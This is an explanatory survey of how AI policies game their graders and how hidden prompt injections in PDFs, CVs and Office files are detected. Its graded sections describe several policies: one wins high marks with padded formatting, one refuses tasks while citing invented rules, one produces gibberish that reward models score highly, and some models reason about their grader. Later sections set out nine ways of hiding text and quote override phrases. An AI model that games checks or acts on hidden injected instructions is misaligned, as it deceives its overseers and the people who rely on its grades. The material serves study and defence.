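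The reward models were trained on shortened answers but could still read complete ones afterwards. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues scored shortened answers differently, by comparing how probable an answer is before and after preference training. The beginning alone predicted people's choices well, although longer excerpts did better.

A grader can plausibly judge an answer by its opening, because answers that start well usually continue well, and an early misunderstanding of the question is rarely corrected later. Cutting the rest may even remove noise. But Qi and colleagues warn that alignment based on shortened answers is shallow. It may improve test results while moving models further from what people value.

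### Why a good average doesn't protect the grader

These accuracy figures come from answers whose writers had no reason to treat the end differently from the beginning, but reinforcement learning can give a policy a reason to do so.

Suppose a judge reads only the first 1,000 tokens of a report and deducts a point for each error. A 2,000-token report has ten errors, spread evenly, so the judge finds five. If the policy adds a 500-token introduction with no errors, the judge reads only 500 tokens of the original report and finds two or three. The score improves, but a person now has a longer report with the same ten errors. The judge may have agreed closely with people on ordinary reports, but that agreement doesn't carry over to reports padded in this way.

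Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and trigger it. In one study, a model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of maths questions still scored 72.02% on a test, compared with 75.85% after training with correct rewards. In another, a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the share of truly correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When adding the word worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the error.

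When a grader always stops reading at the same point, a policy can reliably gain by moving errors past that point or putting less effort into the end, although the limit doesn't by itself reward a bad ending. Grading a randomly chosen passage of each answer would make this strategy less reliable. The scores would be noisier, but the experiment with wrong rewards suggests that policies can tolerate a good deal of noise. Reading the whole answer is safer against this strategy, but some gibberish scores highly only at full length.

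Developers can check whether a grader reads the whole output before training starts. They can take a few hundred good answers, replace the last third of each with nonsense, and score both versions. If the scores hardly change, the grader either doesn't receive the ending or gives it little weight, and a policy trained with that grader could learn to write poor endings.

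## When grader and person see the same text but judge it differently

A grader can see the same complete output as people do and still score it badly. For example, rewritten abstracts received higher ratings, and image scorers failed to mark down distorted pictures. In these cases the errors come from the scoring function s from the first section, and they can be very large.

### From 5% to 95% without getting better

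*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. The project trained four models on each of four task mixtures, for 16 runs in total. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o judged each answer against the reference answer, and only answers it marked correct earned a reward.

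Little changed for about 400 training steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a factual test that the policy had never trained on. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30% to 95%. Su became suspicious because none of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

Su wrote a simple check for whether an answer contained the reference answer, or at least its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference. The untrained model's answers had contained it 8.0% of the time, so the policy had learned nothing useful about these questions. (The post doesn't explain why this sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached 95%.)

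According to the post's summary, 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference, but in its table 6.7% is the share of all 150 answers. About 40 of the roughly 47 answers marked correct lacked the reference, so the right figure is about 15%.

The style of the answers had changed. They had become longer, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up context section.

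To rule out random variation in the grading, Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times. The share marked correct stayed between 32% and 34%. Su then asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting.

This suggests that GPT-4o favours formatted answers in general, but the reformatting model may also have corrected some answers, and Su reports no check for that. Searching the reformatted answers for the reference answer would show how much of the gain came from formatting alone.

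For the policy that had learned the trick, reformatting lowered the HotpotQA score by 4 to 5 points. Su takes this to mean that the policy's style was already close to what the judge scored highest. The SimpleQA results fit this explanation less well, since GPT-4o's reformatting raised the policy's score by 10 points, about as much as for the other models.

Su never saw the behaviour again, but had changed the judge in the meantime. The old prompt was long, with worked examples and rules for special cases such as typos and hedged answers. The new five-line prompt tells the judge to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. The new judge also runs at a setting that removes most of the randomness, though this probably mattered less, since the old judge was already consistent. The post doesn't mention repeating the original run with the old judge, so it's unclear whether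 the same policy would learn the trick again. Even with the old judge, the behaviour appeared in only one of 16 runs.

### Refusals that got top marks

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that scored highly while refusing even to attempt the task.

One study tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is better for training than one that scores straight away. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the study treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and called it the gold-standard judge. This model scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then learned to predict these scores, and the reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The study then used each small judge to train policies,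 and the gold-standard judge scored the results on 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed ordinary reward hacking, eventually getting the highest possible reward from their training judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Training with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters looked like a success because both scores rose, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

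Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then marked the end of its answer and continued in the voice of an outside commentator, who praised the refusal and quoted an invented rule banning exactly this request. The gold-standard judge treated the rule as real and gave the output 9 out of 9.

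The judge already had instructions to look for outputs crafted to get a high score, but its reasoning about the essay included the line "There's no adversarial content." Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

The policy also did well in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. It scored 89.6% there, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on the test's hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It made up user requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

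The small judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers did not predict how policies trained with them would behave. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8, but policies trained with it came to score poorly with the gold-standard judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 85.9, and the policy trained with it learned to deceive the gold-standard judge. Reasoning judges that had not been trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking. Learning to imitate that reasoning therefore probably gave the small judge some of the large model's blind spots, which the policy found while training against the small judge.

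### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) search for nonsense that reward models score highly. Their attacking policy writes ordinary text, but a fixed table swaps each token for another before the reward model receives it. The policy learns only from the resulting scores. This lets reinforcement learning search through strings that a language model would almost never write.

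They tried two tables. One shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other takes the numbers of the attacking model's tokens and looks them up in the reward model's different vocabulary. The main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. For each of 100 requests, they compared eight attacks with an answer by GPT-5:

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
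|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack using another vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attack using a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

A person would see pages of nonsense in outputs that the reward model scores highly. For a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the reward model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points. It gave 43.75 to a string of programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated and mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. Random tokens score badly. The shuffled text averaged −18.15 before training, so the policy had to learn which nonsense scores well.

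The score also rises unevenly with the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues took the responses from the attack that used another vocabulary, truncated them at 256-token intervals, and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions scored below zero, and at 1,792 tokens the average was still only about +7. At the full 2,048 tokens it jumped above +30.

They conclude that the reward model's score depends on length. But cutting a response also removes its ending, so something in the last 256 tokens may cause the high score. Moving that passage to the front would help distinguish these explanations. Training scored only complete responses, so the policy was never rewarded for making the shorter pieces score well. A reward model that read only the first 1,792 tokens would have rejected these responses, but a policy trained on its scores might have found others that it scored highly.

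This was a deliberate search. An ordinary policy is unlikely to drift into such text, because it starts from normal language and most nonsense on the way would score badly. Zhang and colleagues also switched off a common penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Still, the result shows that a top rank on a benchmark is little evidence of how a grader will handle inputs unlike those in the benchmark. Both attacks also worked on a second Skywork model, built on Qwen3, where they beat GPT-5's answers 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

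### Models that reason about their grader

These policies could find their tricks without any idea of a grader, but some newer models do represent their grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as a model adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

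To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences over those of the user or OpenAI's leadership, researchers train two copies of it on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and the user or leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. In two tests, the later version's honesty also depended much more than the earlier version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

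Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 looks for similar thoughts inside the model, using a tool that translates its internal activity into short descriptions. In some coding tasks used for training, the model often represented internally that it would be graded, almost always without saying so in writing. This became more common as training went on. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions, and its reward fell. The effects were mainly on presentation, and such representations were rarer in actual use within the company. Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions and that the researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model.

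Neither publication shows a model hiding text from people. The habits that Anthropic measured are in the text that users read.

### What a person would catch

The usual safeguards would have worked very differently in the three cases above:

| Failure | A person reads a sample | Several judges | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted wrong answers | Yes, if the person has the correct answers | Not with the same judge; others untested | The judge had them and failed; a text search worked |
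| Refusals with invented rules | Yes, immediately | Two further judges also failed | No single correct answer exists |
| Gibberish | Yes, immediately | Untested | GPT-5's suspiciously low scores would be a warning |

Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected, so reading just one would have been enough to arouse suspicion. A trick is harder to catch while it is rare. If it appears in 1% of outputs, a random sample of 100 contains no examples of it 37% of the time. Su's policy looked normal for 400 steps, so one check early in training would have found nothing. Reading the highest-scoring outputs at regular intervals should work better than random sampling, because outputs that use a successful trick are concentrated there.

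People are less reliable judges when an error is plausible. Few readers know the answers to SimpleQA's questions, and a tidy answer with a context section may well impress them too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. Anyone spot-checking factual answers therefore needs to look the facts up, which takes far longer than noticing gibberish.

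### Why more judges add little

Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges. This would have exposed the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, since the gold-standard judge marked them down. But a panel of the small reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might well have approved the refusals. Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish by attacking each reward model separately, and they report no test of whether text that fools one also fools the other.

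Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by having nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes.

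The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, averaging can cancel the errors that judges make individually, but not their shared response to a misleading feature.

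Kohli's items were not written to fool anyone, and the problem gets worse when a model is trained on a grader's judgments. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on school maths problems, with the model judging its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could mistakenly approve. During training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, who all had to agree to accept an answer, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs.

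Zhou then used such a panel as the reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often. The policy had found errors that none of the judges reliably caught. When Qwen3-4B could reason normally, most of its answers were correct, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points.

### When a reference answer helps

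Su's judge approved wrong answers even though it had the correct one, so a reference isn't enough to prevent grading errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that compare a maths answer with a reference. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Another, xVerify, was tested on 14 such empty answers and accepted each on at most 0.4% of problems. The first judge was 97.9% accurate on a policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Yet policies exploited the first judge in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the earlier model in only one.

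Lyu and colleagues can often predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They multiply how often the untrained policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product, whereas the pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the researchers had to plant them in its earlier training. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only attempt that earns any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. That may help explain why Su's policy, which got most of its questions wrong, eventually settled on a trick, although Su didn't test this.

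Appealing writing has less effect on a rule-based checker. Lyu and colleagues' checker agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct answers that lacked the required box. This method works for maths problems with a single numerical answer, but it would be useless for an essay.

When there is no reference answer, a judge can sometimes produce its own. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so a judge that solves 93% of the problems should accept at most 7%. The method doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problems, and a small judge did slightly worse with it on programming tasks.

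Having the judge write its own answer first also works only if the two answers can be compared exactly. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, the judge is already told to answer first, and Liu and colleagues' second policy still scored 86.2%. Many of those prompts are open-ended, so a good answer can differ from the judge's, and the verdict remains a matter of opinion.

Reference answers may be most useful when they are kept out of training. Su's text search is a crude grader, and a policy rewarded by it could list every likely answer. The search exposed the trick because the policy had never trained against it. Zhou likewise did not train on an exact comparison with the correct answers, and used it only to measure the gap between approval and accuracy. For open-ended tasks, a developer could mix in some questions with known answers and check whether the judge's score diverges from the true score.

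## Checking a document's text against its visible page

A judge that receives only a document's extracted text can't tell which words a person would see. Other software can check by rendering the page and comparing the result with the stored text. PhantomLint, Murray's tool for finding hidden instructions, does this for PDFs and web pages.

### How PhantomLint works

Searching for instructions isn't enough, because a paper about prompt injection may quote dozens of them in plain sight. PhantomLint therefore reports text only if it resembles an instruction and is also missing from the visible page. It goes through a document in blocks, which are short runs of text with a known position, and takes these steps for each block:

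1. It compares every stretch of the block with ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review" and "this candidate is well qualified". A small language model measures how similar they are, so the wording can differ.
2. If nothing is similar, it moves on to the next block.
3. Otherwise, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the block and renders that area as a picture.
4. It uses OCR to read the picture.
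5. It lists the words that are in the stored text but not in the OCR result.
6. It reports the words that are both suspicious and missing.

Murray calls steps 3 to 5 the OCR consistency test. A block passes if no words are missing. Suppose a CV contains the block "Fluent in Spanish. This candidate is well qualified." and the second sentence is white. OCR finds only the first three of the eight stored words. The other five are missing from the picture and resemble a phrase on the list, so PhantomLint reports them.

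The area compared has to be small because the test matches words but ignores their positions. If it compared whole pages, it could miss a hidden "ignore all previous instructions" on a page that also quotes those words visibly.

The test doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text. OCR can't return white letters, letters under a picture or letters beyond the edge of the page, because none of them are visible in the rendered area. The extraction program must still find the text, so PhantomLint first switches on a PDF's hidden layers and enlarges its pages. Otherwise, its extractor would skip some text that ChatGPT can receive.

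### Nine ways to hide text

Murray made 16 PDFs and 10 web pages with hidden instructions, which cover nine classes of hiding:

| Class | Why a person can't see the text |
|---|---|
| Matching colours | The letters have the same colour as the background |
| Invisible content | The file tells software not to draw the text |
| Tiny text | The letters are too small to read |
| Obscured text | A picture or shape covers the letters |
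| Off-page text | The letters are outside the visible page |
| Zero-area clipping | The file restricts drawing to an area of no size |
| Zero opacity | The letters are completely transparent |
| Malicious fonts | The font draws a blank shape for every letter |
| Hidden visibility (web pages only) | The page leaves an empty space where the text would be |

PhantomLint detected the hidden instructions in all 26 documents. There were only one or two documents for each method and format, so the result shows that the approach works in principle but not how often it would fail on ordinary files.

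### Tests on real documents

Murray also collected 119 real documents containing instructions to language models. The instructions were hidden in 113 of them, and PhantomLint found at least part of the hidden instructions in every case. It correctly did not flag the other six, where the instructions were visible.

The hidden instructions were in 65 CVs, 42 preprints, three blog posts, two theses and a book chapter. Most of the instructions in CVs were to recommend the applicant, but one was to write a story about Shrek and Donkey. A thesis contained an instruction to replace every word with "cheater", apparently to spoil automatic summaries. One preprint had an instruction for AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered", a trap like the one ICML later used.

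The perfect detection rate is less impressive given how Murray collected the documents. Apart from the known arXiv preprints, they came from Google searches for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "well qualified candidate", which are very similar to those on the tool's own list. Both the search and the tool would probably have missed a hidden instruction with unusual wording.

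To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 and still available, bringing the total to 3,402 documents. The tool flagged three of the ICML papers, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of about 0.092%. In two cases, OCR had trouble with characters from non-English alphabets. The third paper contained a long passage in very small type.

Murray chose this conference because its organisers reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet the tool found none. Authors may have removed the prompts from the final versions. But Murray doesn't report manually checking the unflagged papers, so this test can't show how many hidden prompts the tool misses.

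### Why half the flags could be wrong

Suppose a conference receives 24,000 submissions, 24 of which contain hidden instructions, and PhantomLint catches all 24. If it also flags 0.092% of the other 23,976, it will raise about 22 false alarms. Only 24 of the 46 flags, or 52%, will be correct.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of documents with hidden instructions, r is the share of those that the tool catches, and f is its false positive rate. When hidden instructions are rare and the tool catches nearly all of them, the result depends mainly on how p compares with f. In the example, p is 0.1% and f is 0.092%, so right and wrong flags are about equally common. With 240 doctored papers, 92% of flags would be right, and with only three, 12% would be.

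Three false alarms are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.27%, which would mean between 5 and 65 false alarms at this conference. The share of flags that are correct would be 83% with 5 false alarms and 27% with 65.

An editor could check 46 papers in an afternoon, so this method is good enough for deciding which papers a person should look at, but it would be a very poor basis for automatic rejection. It might also make more errors on papers with non-English characters, which caused two of the three errors.

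On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68.25 seconds per ICML paper and 43.75 seconds per document for the 119 mostly shorter documents. At the ICML rate, one laptop would need about 19 days to check 24,000 papers, though the work is easy to divide among many computers.

### What the comparison misses

PhantomLint never checks hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction, such as the lists of skills in the hireEZ CVs or the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz. Detectors that read only text also handle such cases poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 of the hireEZ CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. One detector found 7 of the 100 and another found 5. The third found 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the CVs.

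Removing the phrase list would let PhantomLint report hidden keywords too. But it would then have to run OCR on everything, and any misread word could cause a false alarm. The false positive rate at ICML was low partly because the tool compared only a little of each paper.

The comparison also starts from the extracted text, so it misses visible words that the extractor dropped. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten programs that extract text from Office files and found that several skip the footers of Word documents. In one of Li's test files, a manual's footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi, and a model given only the main text would not receive this limit.

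A check that compares words but ignores their order misses another kind of error. Li made a slide with three separate text boxes that together read "Contractor indemnifies Client". Some extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses who has to pay. Both versions contain the same words, so the check finds no difference.

OCR can also detect text that people can't see. The program that PhantomLint uses can read letters a single shade off white on a white page, and would wrongly count them as visible. To prevent this, Murray blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, but too much blurring would also erase pale captions that people can read.

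A document can be manipulative even when its text matches its visible page. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, points out that comparing the two blocks common forms of prompt injection but can't stop manipulation through legitimate-looking presentation.

### Hidden text that belongs in the file

A scanned PDF's invisible text layer passes the check if it is accurate, but an old layer full of recognition errors produces many mismatches. A PDF can also store replacement text for a passage, for example to help screen readers. Liu and Ming (2026) note in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that replacement text and separate text extraction were designed for accessibility, searching and copying, long before language models read PDFs.

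In Office files, hidden content is ordinary. Li examined 2,229 files from a government document collection and national open-data portals:

| File type | Content | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | Speaker notes | 71% |
| Presentations | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| Word documents | Hidden text | 7% |
| Spreadsheets | Hidden sheets | 6% |
| Spreadsheets | Number formats that materially change the displayed value | 7% |

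The last row includes a common way of showing amounts in thousands. A cell that stores 1,000,000 can display $1,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors Li tested returned the stored number. Flagging every such difference would produce far too many alarms, but a grader checking a budget could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Some PDFs are just faulty. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) reports that 15 of 48 papers downloaded from a reviewing site had font problems that made pages partly or fully unreadable. An automatic check wrongly flagged three more papers. An early attempt to clean the files damaged the fonts in three PDFs, so repairs can create new differences between the text and the visible page.

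Conference organisers also hide text in submissions, as ICML and NeurIPS did to catch reviewers who use chatbots. *IntraGuard* (2026) proposes giving hidden text the same font size and position as normal text, so that reviewers can't easily filter it out. Comparing the document's text with the visible page might still reveal it. Organisers who want to screen submissions should therefore do so before adding their own hidden text, or every paper could look suspicious.

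### Three designs

A grading system can use the visible page in three ways:

| Design | What the grader receives | What happens to hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Flag mismatches | The extracted text, after a separate check | A person reviews flagged files |
| Use only pictures | Images of the pages | It never reaches the grader |
| Use both views | The extracted text and the images | The grader compares them, and a person decides unclear cases |

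Tests from 2026 show that each design has a cost, although most of them measured detection or question answering, not the accuracy of grades.

### Flagging mismatches

Flagging leaves the normal grading process unchanged, but it depends on having few false alarms. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs to test this. For each document with a hidden instruction, they included a harmless look-alike made from the same original, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing edits to the file. Their detector combined the extracted text with technical signs such as white letters and text outside the page.

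In a test on 2,919 documents, the detector missed only 2 of 973 hidden instructions but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, the imaginary conference with 24,000 submissions would have about 960 false alarms. The actual number would probably be much lower, since the published accuracy figures imply that all 78 false alarms were among the look-alikes. But the PDFs were all artificial, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that the detector works broadly on real ones.

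A detector can also score highly for the wrong reason. Another model in the same study used only the words in each file and got a perfect score, but it failed checks for whether it had learned quirks of the test files.

Rendering a PDF and running OCR is also slow, taking more than 20 seconds per academic paper. Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in a PDF without rendering it, which took less than 0.3 seconds per paper. But it gave 6.81% of 4,722 papers a "high-confidence" warning about fonts. All 30 warnings that they inspected were harmless, mostly side effects of LaTeX, the typesetting software popular with researchers. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files to render and compare, not to reject files.

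### Giving the grader only pictures

Zhou and colleagues noted that hidden text doesn't reach a grader that receives only images. Such a grader may still read visible instructions, and two studies tested how often models follow them.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) converted untrusted text into an image of black letters on a white background before giving it to ten models. On one set of documents, the success rate of injected commands fell from 75% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3. In another test, attackers who could adapt their wording still succeeded in 97.8% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

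The researchers think models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures because their training mostly teaches them to follow text instructions. When they trained three models on harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of commands injected through pictures rose by 13 to 19 points. Models' resistance to such commands could therefore weaken if developers train future models to follow more instructions on the screen.

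Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested six models on 191 questions about documents. They inserted commands to add a marker to the answer, change its format or replace it with a fixed phrase. They also wrote questions that require combining two passages and scored those answers by their word overlap with the correct ones, up to 100 points. Each cell shows the result for text and then for pictures:

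| Model | Added the marker | Replaced the answer | Score on two-passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 98.7% → 78.0% | 59.2 → 36.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% | 86.7 → 77.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% | 82.0 → 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 30.6% → 0.2% | 83.5 → 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 0.2% → 0% | 82.1 → 82.9 |
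| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 3.6% → 0% | 87.8 → 85.1 |

Qwen's results show why testing a single command isn't enough. When given a picture, it hardly ever followed the command to add the marker, but it usually still followed the one to replace the answer. Larger letters or sharper pictures made it more likely to follow commands, while coarse pictures made it worse at answering ordinary questions. Four of the models lost little or no accuracy even on the two-passage questions, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

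Whether the grader receives a picture of the page or an OCR transcript also matters. Both remove hidden text, but a transcript turns visible commands back into text. On 89 documents, Qwen followed 41.8% of the commands to add a marker or change the format when it received transcripts, and 1.1% when it received pictures.

Pictures are also poor at conveying exact details. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested three models on 100 software repair tasks each. Showing tool results as pictures lowered the success rate from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. A single misread character can ruin a code change, and a grader could similarly misread a character in an account number or a formula.

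Images also cost more to process. In the tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, the total cost at most doubled, because much of each prompt remained text. Li estimates that rendering a whole Office document and reading it with a vision model costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text. Li suggests a cheaper method that uses the file's formatting rules to work out what a person would see. It takes about half a millisecond per document and leaves difficult cases to a renderer.

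Liu and Ming tested Gemini's web chat with 25 ways of making a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. None of them affected the chatbot's answers when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the altered page at the end, 21 of them did. Liu and Ming infer that the service switches from pictures to extracted text for long documents, and cost might be the reason. The user gets no notice of the switch, so someone who tested the chatbot on a short paper could wrongly conclude that a long thesis was safe too.

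Even with a perfect picture of the page, a model doesn't see it as a person would. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) found that vision models read only one of two overlapping layers of text when people could read both. A model may also follow text that people would easily overlook. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stopped following an instruction in a picture when the text almost matched the background, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed it.

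### Giving it both views

Zhang and colleagues' study of hireEZ CVs includes the most informative test of using both views. One detector was the rule-based program behind the 1% figure. Another gave GPT-5 the extracted text and pictures of the pages, and asked it to find text that was missing from the pictures. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 CVs, and the researchers checked a sample of the flags by hand:

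| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100% |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60% |
| Comparison of both views only | 85 | 85 | 48.2% |

The detectors made different mistakes. The rules flagged decorative text and leftover watermarks, while GPT-5 sometimes misclassified visible text as hidden. A flag from both was therefore much more reliable than a flag from only one.

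This supports asking a person when the two detectors disagree. If these rates hold for all the flagged CVs, about 207 of the 361 disputed ones contained hidden manipulation. An employer who acted only when both detectors flagged a CV would miss those 207, or 29% of the roughly 724 real cases that at least one detector found. To check the disputed cases, a person would need to look at only about one CV in 170.

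Comparing a CV's text with its visible page took about 25 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents, while the rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost 0.01 cents. The comparison also timed out on some documents, especially CVs of more than 20 pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would also make the model less likely to lose track.

The study didn't test whether a grader gives better scores when it receives both views. It may not, because the hidden text still reaches the model and could influence both its comparison and its score. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with reviewer models, a separate detector that removed hidden prompts worked better than asking the reviewer to watch for them, which suggests separating detection from grading.

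Silently removing text that doesn't match the page may discard evidence of tampering. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes sending mismatched text layers to a person, but deleting white text and zero-width characters automatically and logging the changes. Deleting zero-width characters could damage names in Persian or Indian scripts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly proposes giving the model a cleaned application and recording anomalies in a report. With such a record, an applicant whose CV template contained hidden text could at least learn what the software found and explain it.
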